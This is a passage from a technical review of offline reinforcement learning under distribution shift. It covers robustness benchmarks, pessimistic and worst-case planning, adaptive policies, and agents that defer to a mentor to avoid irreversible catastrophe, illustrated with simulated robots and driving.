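An experiment with teams of simulated agents produced the opposite ranking. Hidaoui, Ebead and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested three methods in four cooperative settings, including a warehouse where robots fetch and return shelves. They trained on 28 tasks, each a configuration of one setting, such as a warehouse layout with a set number of robots. They tested on 34 other tasks, chosen to differ from the training tasks in ways such as the number of agents or the size of the grid.

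All three methods used the same type of network, a sequence model that chooses the agents' actions one after another, basing each on those already chosen. One method copied the recorded actions, another used a version of CQL, and the third, Oryx, used a different cautious way of learning from rewards. The two methods that used rewards did better than imitation on the held-out tasks, especially when the recordings were of mixed quality. Hidaoui and colleagues themselves contrast this with the Procgen results, though they still call imitation a surprisingly strong baseline.

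The researchers' headline figure is a 3.2-fold average increase in scores on unseen tasks from training on many tasks instead of one. The increase was 5.4-fold in the warehouse, 3.2-fold in a combat game, 2.9-fold in a puzzle about connecting points on a grid and 1.3-fold in a foraging game. These figures are averaged over all three methods, including imitation, so they measure the benefit of varied data, not the difference between pessimistic learning and imitation. Here too, varied data mattered more than plentiful data. When the researchers added recordings of the same warehouse tasks, scores rose on the training tasks but levelled off on the new ones. Larger networks, up to 13 million parameters, raised scores on both.

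The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the reversal, and neither isolates one of them:

- In Procgen, the mixed recordings came from two versions of one agent, both fairly skilled. The multi-agent recordings sampled each task's agents at regular intervals while they learned, so they included beginners as well as experts. A learner that can tell good play from bad has more to gain from such data.
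- The value-based methods in the Procgen study came from research on single environments. Hidaoui and colleagues adapted theirs to many tasks. Every training batch drew equally on all the tasks, and the network learned values by sorting them into ranges, which makes training less sensitive to tasks with very different reward scales.
- In the multi-agent study, scores on the training tasks stayed fairly high as the number of tasks grew, except in the warehouse. The Procgen learners struggled even with the levels they had seen.

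Some direct evidence supports data quality as an explanation. In the foraging game, where the recorded agents quickly became experts, the version of CQL got worse as the researchers added tasks. They suspect that the large share of expert play was the cause, since earlier work had found CQL sensitive to narrow, high-quality data. But imitation still performed best on the mixed Procgen data, half of which came from weaker play, so data quality cannot be the whole explanation.

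The range of recorded situations also appears to matter. Park and colleagues (2024) reported in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* that offline learners often fall short because the policy generalises poorly to situations outside the data, and less because it chooses badly in familiar ones. This can happen even in an unchanged world, since the new policy may reach situations that were not recorded. Recordings of poor play that covered many situations helped, as did methods that adjust the policy while it is in use. Recordings made throughout training, which include beginners' play, probably cover more situations than recordings of two skilled players.

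### Changed physics, sensors and timing

In the tests so far, the records contained variety. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, tested offline agents whose records came from only one version of an environment. It also tested online agents, which learn by acting, and some of these had trained under varied physics or disturbances. The researchers collected existing methods in one software library, trained each by its own procedure, and then tested the frozen agents under altered conditions. The main comparison covered 20 methods, 14 of them designed for robustness, on running robots, robot arms and hands, mazes and simulated vehicles. It used 110 altered conditions for online methods and 110 for offline methods, with five training runs per method and 20 episodes per condition.

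The researchers sorted the conditions into four levels of severity. For the running robots, the mildest level raised or lowered gravity, body dimensions or motor strength by 10%, and the most severe by 40%. Scores were scaled so that 0 is usually the score of a random policy and 100 that of a strong reference policy. Both the robust and the standard methods scored lower as the changes grew, and the robust methods' lead shrank from 10.3 points at the mildest level to 5.1 at the most severe.

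Some of the four offline methods in the "standard" group already guard against unfamiliar actions. IQL never evaluates actions missing from the data, MOPO penalizes uncertain predictions, and TD3+BC keeps the policy close to the recorded actions. For offline learning, the comparison therefore measures what a robust method adds to these protections.

To answer that more precisely, Chen and colleagues subtracted from each method's score the score of the algorithm it builds on. They also compared each group with the average of all six standard methods, online and offline. The gains in points, with 95% intervals, were:

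| Group | Gain over own base algorithm | Gain over all standard methods | Methods in first comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Online, altered learning rule | 5.5 (2.8 to 8.3) | 9.5 | 3 |
| Online, varied training environment | 6.6 (3.8 to 9.6) | 9.6 | 2 |
| Offline, altered learning rule | 3.8 (0.8 to 6.4) | 2.9 | 1 |
| Offline, altered data | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.1) | 7.6 | 1 |
| Offline, generated futures | 2.5 (−0.3 to 4.9) | 9.8 | 3 |

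The three methods in the last row train on possible futures that a learned model generates. As a group, they beat the standard methods by 9.8 points, but all three build on IQL, which accounts for most of that lead. They add 2.5 points to IQL, and the interval for that gain includes zero. The other two offline groups in the first comparison also consist of IQL with one addition, so the five offline methods together show a small benefit at best.

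The first comparison omits three robust offline methods, including RFQI, which uses the worst-case backup, because the library has no non-robust counterparts for them. The figures therefore do not show how much adding worst-case planning to an algorithm improves it.

Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons for the small offline gains. A fixed dataset may contain little that resembles the changed conditions, and the conservative updates that keep an offline learner from overestimating values may also limit how robust it can become. Both problems can affect a hopping robot, which may need to push harder under stronger gravity than it ever did in its recorded data. A method that keeps to recorded actions cannot choose that push, even if it plans for the worst case, but an online method that trains in a simulator with varied gravity can discover it.

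### Which change a method resists

The developers of a robust method usually say which kind of change it should withstand. Chen and colleagues tested methods on the hopping robot under 22 individual changes to sensors, actions, physics and timing, and found that these claims did not reliably predict where a method would do best. One method, which varies the physics during training, did best under changed physics, as intended, but also under delays. Another, which trains against an opponent that tampers with its sensor readings, did best under faulty sensors and also under faulty actions. Among the offline methods, which one did best depended on the kind of change. A designer who chooses a method by its description may therefore pick the wrong one, and the ranking may differ on another robot.

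Delays are easy to overlook because they do not change gravity, motors or sensors. The robot carries out a command that it chose for its position a moment ago. On a slow task, this may make its path slightly clumsy, but a balancing robot falls over. On the hopper, delay reduced the strongest methods' scores by about two thirds. No pessimism penalty can reveal this problem in advance, because every action in the recordings takes effect immediately.

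The researchers also combined changes, using mixtures from two projects on transferring robot policies from simulation to hardware. The hopper had altered friction, body mass and motor strength, along with noisy motors, a delay of one or two control steps (8 to 16 milliseconds) and an occasional push of 119 newtons. A second robot, an arm that pushes an object to a goal, had changed masses and damping, noisy sensors, irregular control timing and a goal moved by a quarter of a metre. The researchers tested the strongest offline method, RORL, which combines pessimism with training on slightly altered situations, and the strongest online method. Every combination lowered scores more than any of its component changes did alone, and both methods scored less than half of what they had in the normal environment.

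The drop was that large partly because the test was severe. In the arm's scenario, the mass of each segment could be anywhere from 3% to 32 times its normal value, far beyond ordinary wear. The hopper's physical changes were milder, with body mass between 81% and 117% of normal, so its result is more relevant to the changes a robot might meet in practice.

Combined changes also make worst-case planning harder, because a set that covers each change separately may not cover them together. Qiao and colleagues proposed a method that learns from a few records of the robot's own environment and many from a different one. Its allowance ε limits how far a simulated next state may be from the real one. Suppose the simulator misplaces the next state by 0.06, and wear later moves the real state another 0.05 away from the simulated one. An allowance of 0.1 covers either displacement alone, but not their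 total of 0.11. RobustRLlib does not include this method, and its offline learners have no second environment to learn from, so the small gains in its table do not measure how much records from one might help.

### Humanoids, drawers and a battery

RobustRLlib extends the tests to more elaborate simulated robots, though its agents learn online or by imitation rather than by pessimistic offline methods. On a humanoid robot, the two policies with the highest scores stayed upright for the full 20 seconds in only about a quarter of episodes when their commands arrived late. On a task where an arm opens a drawer, one policy trained with varied physics opened it almost every time but exceeded the allowed strain on the robot's joints in every episode. SPiDR, a method that penalises uncertain safety outcomes, opened the drawer about as often, in 99.6% of episodes, and stayed within the limit in 84%.

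The last experiment used π₀.₅, a *vision-language-action model*, which takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Chen and colleagues trained it further on recorded demonstrations of two arms inserting a battery into a computer mouse. They then applied eight kinds of change, one at a time. The model kept 95% of its normal performance under the largest change in gravity, but 33% under the heaviest image blur.

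How much the images changed did not predict how much the policy's performance fell. The heaviest blur altered the images by only about 13%, but it did more harm than changes in brightness, which altered them about seven times as much and had almost no effect on performance. Blur presumably removes fine detail that the task needs, such as the edges of the battery slot, while a darker picture keeps it. A measure of unfamiliarity that counts changed pixels would have rated the brightness changes as more unfamiliar than the blur.

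The researchers scored the model in simulation by how closely its joints followed the recorded demonstrations, not by whether it inserted the battery. This score would penalise a policy that recovered from a disturbance with a different but successful movement, and might favour one that followed the demonstration closely but missed the slot by a millimetre. The experiment also tested only one model on one task. However, the simulated changes covered a range that included real conditions. The delay and command error logged on the physical robot were 83 milliseconds and 0.020 radians, both matching the second of the four severity levels.

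RobustRLlib's main comparison has two weaknesses. Methods that share a base algorithm mostly trained for the same number of steps, but the strongest online method trained for about five million, the number its developers used, while the standard algorithm it extends trained for two million. Some of the stronger method's lead may therefore come from longer training. The offline methods had only one dataset of about a million steps for each task, and on the running robots it came from a moderately skilled policy. The evidence from Procgen and the multi-agent tasks suggests that the offline results would depend on how varied the data were, which RobustRLlib did not test.

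## What can an agent do when everything around it is unfamiliar?

When ice covers the whole building, the pessimism penalty is the same for every route, so the robot can't use its scores to choose one. It could head back to places its logs cover, or pick a plan that looks acceptable under several models of the data. It could also try a route and learn from the result, or ask someone who has dealt with ice. Which of these works depends on what the change has left intact.

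### Going back to familiar ground

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers the estimated values of unrecorded actions, but only in recorded states. In a state missing from the data, a network trained this way can still produce a high value that the data do not support. *Dealing with the Unknown* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2021) extends CQL to such states with a method called PessORL. It trains several models of the dynamics on the data and treats a state as unfamiliar if their predictions there disagree. It then lowers the values of unfamiliar states, most strongly where those values are high, and raises the values of recorded states. A policy trained on these values prefers actions that lead towards recorded states.

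The designer cannot simply increase the weight of this extra term. Li and colleagues prove that if the weight is large enough, unfamiliar states have lower values on average than recorded ones, which draws the agent back. But they also prove that the learned values stay below the true ones only if the weight is small enough relative to that of CQL's own term. This second result assumes exact knowledge of the rewards and dynamics. With limited data, it still holds for recorded states and actions but not for others, because the data contain no rewards or transitions for them.

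The most relevant test of PessORL used a maze. The data were about 1,000 expert runs, all from the same starting point to the same goal, and in the test the agent started from random points. No policy can avoid such a change in starting states, but an agent can recover from it. PessORL got higher returns than CQL, imitation and the other methods in both a hard and a "super hard" maze, with three training runs each. The recovery presumably relies on the network generalising from the recorded moves, because a low value marks an unfamiliar corner as a bad place to be but does not identify the way out.

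PessORL scored higher than CQL on 22 of 24 standard benchmark tasks in unchanged environments, but more than half of these leads were smaller than the reported variation between training runs. It did worse with some expert recordings, scoring 71 on those of the half-cheetah, where imitation scored 94. Li and colleagues attribute this to value estimates that were too conservative.

A later method, SCAS, is more selective about where the agent should return to. It steers the agent from unfamiliar states towards familiar states of high value (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression*). This matters if the logs contain states that the agent should avoid, such as the last moments before a fall. Mao and colleagues report that SCAS also makes the policy more robust when the environment is disturbed.

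Returning to a familiar place works only if the way back behaves as it did in the records. If somebody shoves the robot two metres off its route, it can drive back because the floor hasn't changed. If the corridor has iced over, the movement that used to take the robot back may make it slide further away, and if the whole building has iced over, it has nowhere familiar to go. Going back can also do harm when the changed place still looks familiar. A robot that strayed from the resurfaced route A would return to a route that now works 30% of the time.

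### Choosing the plan with the best worst score

The clearest success for pessimism in new surroundings comes from simulated driving. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Filos, Tigas and colleagues, 2020) presents robust imitative planning, which trains several models on recordings of an expert driver, each on a different random resample. Each model scores a possible path by how likely the expert would be to drive it in the given scene. The car then looks for the path whose lowest score across the models is highest, while also heading for its destination.

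Suppose a car trained in a town without roundabouts reaches one. In this invented example, a score closer to zero is better:

| Path | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Lowest | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight over the island | −1 | −1 | −6 | −6 | −2.7 |
| Into the oncoming lane | −7 | −5 | −1 | −7 | −4.3 |
| Round the circle | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 |

A car with only one of these models would drive over the island or into the oncoming lane. Averaging the models' scores would narrowly favour driving over the island, but comparing each route's lowest score favours going round the circle.

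Unlike the penalty on the ice, the models' scores can rank unfamiliar paths, because the models can learn regularities, such as keeping to the lane, that also apply on roads they were not trained on. If no such regularity carries over to the new scene, the scores are arbitrary, and the path whose lowest score is highest may be no better than the others.

The models together approximate a confidence set. Such a set gave no protection on the resurfaced route A, which the logs covered well. A roundabout is different because recordings from a town without roundabouts contain little information about how to drive on one. The models' predictions for it can therefore continue to differ even after many more recordings from that town.

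To test the method, Filos and colleagues built a benchmark called CARNOVEL in the driving simulator CARLA. The recordings came from the simulator's own autopilot in one town. The test scenes included roundabouts, hills and turns that were not right angles, none of which appeared in training. The shares of trips that reached the destination without an infraction were:

| Method | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
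| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conditional imitation learning | 66% | 60% | 20% |
| Single imitative model | 74% | 70% | 20% |
| Several models, highest score | 69% | 75% | 6% |
| Several models, average score | 84% | 97.5% | 38% |
| Several models, lowest score | 87% | 87.5% | 42% |

The last three rows show the effect of caution best, because they differ only in how they combine the scores. On roundabouts, using the lowest score instead of the highest raised the success rate from 6% to 42%. On hills, averaging did better than the lowest score. One possible reason is that a single badly trained model can rule out a good path. Filos and colleagues suggest softer alternatives to taking the lowest score when one model is needlessly pessimistic. Each kind of scene had 40 to 70 trips, and the standard errors on unusual turns were as high as 14 points, so the differences there are weak evidence.

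The best method still failed on 58% of roundabout trips. It also did not clearly reduce infractions per kilometre there (4.3 in the paper's units, against 4.6 for conditional imitation). Two of the earlier methods in the comparison had almost 100% success in CARLA's standard challenge, where the test town had the same kinds of road as in training, but they succeeded on only 20% and 8% of roundabout trips.

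On real driving data from Boston, the lowest-score rule predicted the driver's path with an average error about 10% smaller than a single model's. Filos and colleagues did not control how the test scenes differed from the training scenes, so this result provides little evidence about distribution shift.

The experiments also don't test changes in how the car responds. The method chooses a path, and Filos and colleagues assume that a separate controller can turn that path into steering, throttle and braking. That assumption would fail on an icy road, and none of the models includes any information about tyres.

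### Trying something and learning from the result

An agent that can observe the results of its actions does not have to commit to one plan. Suppose a robot has ten steps left and a choice of three actions. One is familiar and safe, and earns a reward of 0.6 per step. The other two are unfamiliar. One of them earns 1 per step and the other earns nothing, but the robot has no idea which is which. The table gives the robot's total reward if it can recover from an error and if an error ends all further reward.

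| Strategy | Average, errors recoverable | Worst case, errors recoverable | Average, errors fatal | Worst case, errors fatal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always take the safe action | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Pick an unfamiliar action and keep to it | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Try an unfamiliar action, switch if it fails | 9.5 | 9 | 5 | 0 |

If errors are recoverable, the robot can try one unfamiliar action and switch to the other if it fails, which earns 10 when the first guess is right and 9 when it is wrong. The pessimism penalty would still keep the robot on the safe action, because it scores each unfamiliar action separately and gives both a low score. Worst-case planning over strategies as well as single actions would instead select trying and switching, which always earns at least 9, while the safe action always earns 6. The robot therefore loses reward here more because its policy cannot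 respond to what happens than because it is cautious.

Whether the robot should try also depends on how many steps remain. With one step left, trying averages 0.5 and the safe action yields 0.6, so the robot should take the safe action. With two steps left, trying averages 1.5 and the safe action yields 1.2, so it should try. A planner that considers only the worst case would try only with at least three steps left.

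Ni and colleagues put this idea in general terms, building on work by Ghosh and colleagues from 2021 and 2022. The records usually fit many possible environments that agree on what they contain and differ elsewhere. The agent is in one of these environments but cannot see which, so its identity works like a hidden part of the state. What happens after deployment provides evidence about it:

Pr(environment | logs, experience) ∝ Pr(environment | logs) · Pr(experience | environment)

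Suppose the robot on the ice can take route A or route B. One works 50% of the time and the other 10%, and the robot considers each equally likely to be the better one. If it tries A and fails, the chance that A is the worse route rises from 50% to 64%, so it should try B next. A policy that looks only at the current state cannot switch routes in response to the failure, because the state is the same before and after it.

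The kind of adaptive policy that Ni and colleagues propose must remember what has happened since deployment, explore enough, and correct itself when an attempt fails. It can adapt without changing its parameters, by conditioning on its history or planning ahead with a learned model. It can also adapt through small parameter updates during use or through further training.

This works for missing coverage, but it is not enough for a changed environment, because beliefs based only on the logs depend on the compliance assumption. After 900 trips along route A, a robot that relies on its logs is nearly certain that A works about 80% of the time, and it would need hundreds of failures to conclude otherwise. If it instead starts with a 5% chance that the floor has changed and that A now works 30% of the time, three failures in a row raise that chance to 69%. A's expected success rate is then 45%,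 so a robot that knows B works half the time would switch. But the designer has to choose the 5% and the 30%, just as with an uncertainty set.

Ni and colleagues also address two arguments for conservatism, that offline learners overestimate the values of unfamiliar actions and that an agent in a high-stakes setting should not experiment. They reply that planning over long horizons can limit overestimation, and that an adaptive policy can still be cautious. They accept that some conservatism may be necessary, and suggest that designers could adjust it after deployment. But they acknowledge that overestimation returns when designers relax the explicit conservatism, and that avoiding it without becoming conservative again is a central difficulty. Theory for adaptive offline learners is mostly missing, and tests so far have mainly used bandit-like problems or modified versions of existing tasks.

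The objection about high stakes is harder to answer. If errors are fatal, trying an unfamiliar action averages 5 in the ten-step example, below the 6 that the safe action earns, and half of the robots that try it end up with nothing. If only half of all errors are fatal, trying it averages 7.25, but one robot in four still ends up with nothing. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the designer cares about the average or the lost robots. The robot also has no data on how often errors are fatal, because nobody recorded what happens after an error on ice.

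### Asking somebody who knows

The fatal version of the example is a known obstacle in learning theory. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call it the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell in advance which is which. No method can guarantee a good result without further assumptions, but one reply from somebody who knows the right action solves the problem. In the ten-step example, asking once and then taking the right action earns 10, minus any penalty for asking. The answer is worth 4 if errors are fatal, but only 0.5 on average if they are recoverable, because the robot could then have found the right action for itself.

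Filos and colleagues tested this in their driving benchmark with AdaRIP, a variant of their method. When the models' scores for the chosen path differ by more than a set threshold, AdaRIP hands control to an expert and learns from what the expert does. In 50 scenes that led to a crash, disagreement between the models four seconds beforehand was a useful sign of trouble, but a single model's score was not. On the scenes where the method had done worst, its success rate rose as the expert gave more demonstrations. The expert was the simulator's autopilot, which can take over at once, whereas a human in the driver's seat would have to be paying attention.

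#### What Cohen and Hutter's guarantee covers

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, prove a guarantee for an idealised pessimistic agent that can hand decisions to a mentor, either a human or a policy known to be safe. The agent has many models of the world and assigns a probability to each. At every step, it selects the most probable models until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, such as 95%, and finds the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models.

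The agent then decides whether to act on that policy or let the mentor choose. It draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, according to its beliefs, and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. It lets the mentor choose if that estimate exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case value is zero.

Suppose an event, such as driving on ice, has never happened. We can then imagine an alternative world that matches the true one exactly until the event occurs, after which all rewards are zero forever. Nothing the agent has observed can distinguish the two worlds, so the ratio of its beliefs in them stays the same. If β is high enough, the alternative world is always in the set that the agent plans for, and any action that would cause the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then prefers another action or,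 if every action would cause the event, hands over to the mentor.

This explains why more data do not make the agent less cautious. A confidence set for route A's success rate narrows as the agent makes more trips, but trips on dry floors provide no evidence about what happens after the first trip on ice. The designers also don't have to describe the event or know that it is bad.

The theorem says that, with probability at least

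1 − (1 − β)/w

the agent never causes the event for the first time during its whole lifetime, where w is its initial belief in the twin world. If w is 0.001, then β = 0.95 guarantees nothing, and a 99% guarantee requires β = 0.99999. Letting the mentor act alone for a while at first can help, because the agent's belief in the true world, and in its twin, may grow in the meantime.

Unprecedented events can still happen under the guarantee. The mentor may cause one while in control. An event may also be unavoidable whatever the agent does, in which case every action has a worst-case value of zero and the agent hands control to the mentor before the event happens. The theorem also covers only the first occurrence. Once the mentor has driven on ice, driving on ice has a precedent, although taking route A on ice may not.

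Cohen and Hutter trust the mentor to choose safe actions, rather than trusting a supervisor to step in at the right moment. A supervisor watching the agent may fail to recognise a complicated sequence of actions that ends in disaster, even if they would never have carried out that sequence themselves.

Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent's policy gets at least as much reward as the mentor's, and that the probability of handing over to the mentor falls to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one of their examples, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action with reward 1 and an action with reward 0.5. The agent ends up taking the better action more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

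Instead of compliance, the proof assumes that the true world is among the agent's models. These models may depend on the whole history, so they can include a world that changes over time. But a collection large enough to make this assumption safe is far too large to compute with. The results on reward and on handing over also apply only in the limit of a very long life and give no figure for any finite time.

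#### How often does the agent have to ask?

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent whose only aim is to avoid catastrophe, meaning irreparable harm. In each round it sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor. Because one failure is enough, its overall chance of success is the product of its chances of getting through each round. A 0.1% risk per round leaves a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 rounds, and a 0.01% risk leaves 90%. The agent therefore needs to reduce its total risk across all rounds, not just its average risk per round.

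Their first result is that, in general, an agent that asks its mentor for help less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could always have avoided one. Their second result is that the agent can avoid this if the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where mistakes are repairable. The agent's risk then approaches the mentor's, and the rate at which it asks for help falls to zero.

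The agent decides when to ask by comparing the present situation with those it has already asked about. For this to work, the mentor's advice has to carry over between similar situations. Let μ(x, a) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe with action a in situation x, and let m(x) be the mentor's choice there. Plaut and colleagues assume that

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

for some constant L, where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two situations. With L = 0.1 and a distance of 0.02, following the old advice adds at most 0.2 percentage points to the risk. The agent doesn't need to know L.

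The 2025 paper extends this to agents that also pursue rewards, in worlds with infinitely many states, irreversible actions and no resets. It compares the agent with the path the mentor would have taken from the same start, so an agent that fell into Hell and then did as well as possible there would count as a failure. The agent's average shortfall relative to the mentor and the rate at which it asks for help both approach zero as the run gets longer.

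That run can be very long when there are many variables. If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, the bound on the average shortfall shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps. After a million steps, ignoring constants, the bound is about 0.03 if n is 1 and 0.53 if n is 10. The agent also starts with no knowledge, and Plaut and colleagues leave the use of recorded data to future work.

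The assumption about similar situations also fails when the agent cannot detect what has changed. The resurfaced floor along route A looks just like the old one, so the robot would match it with earlier trips on which the mentor chose A and take that route without asking, even though it now works only 30% of the time. It would ask on the ice, provided its sensors could tell ice from a wet floor.
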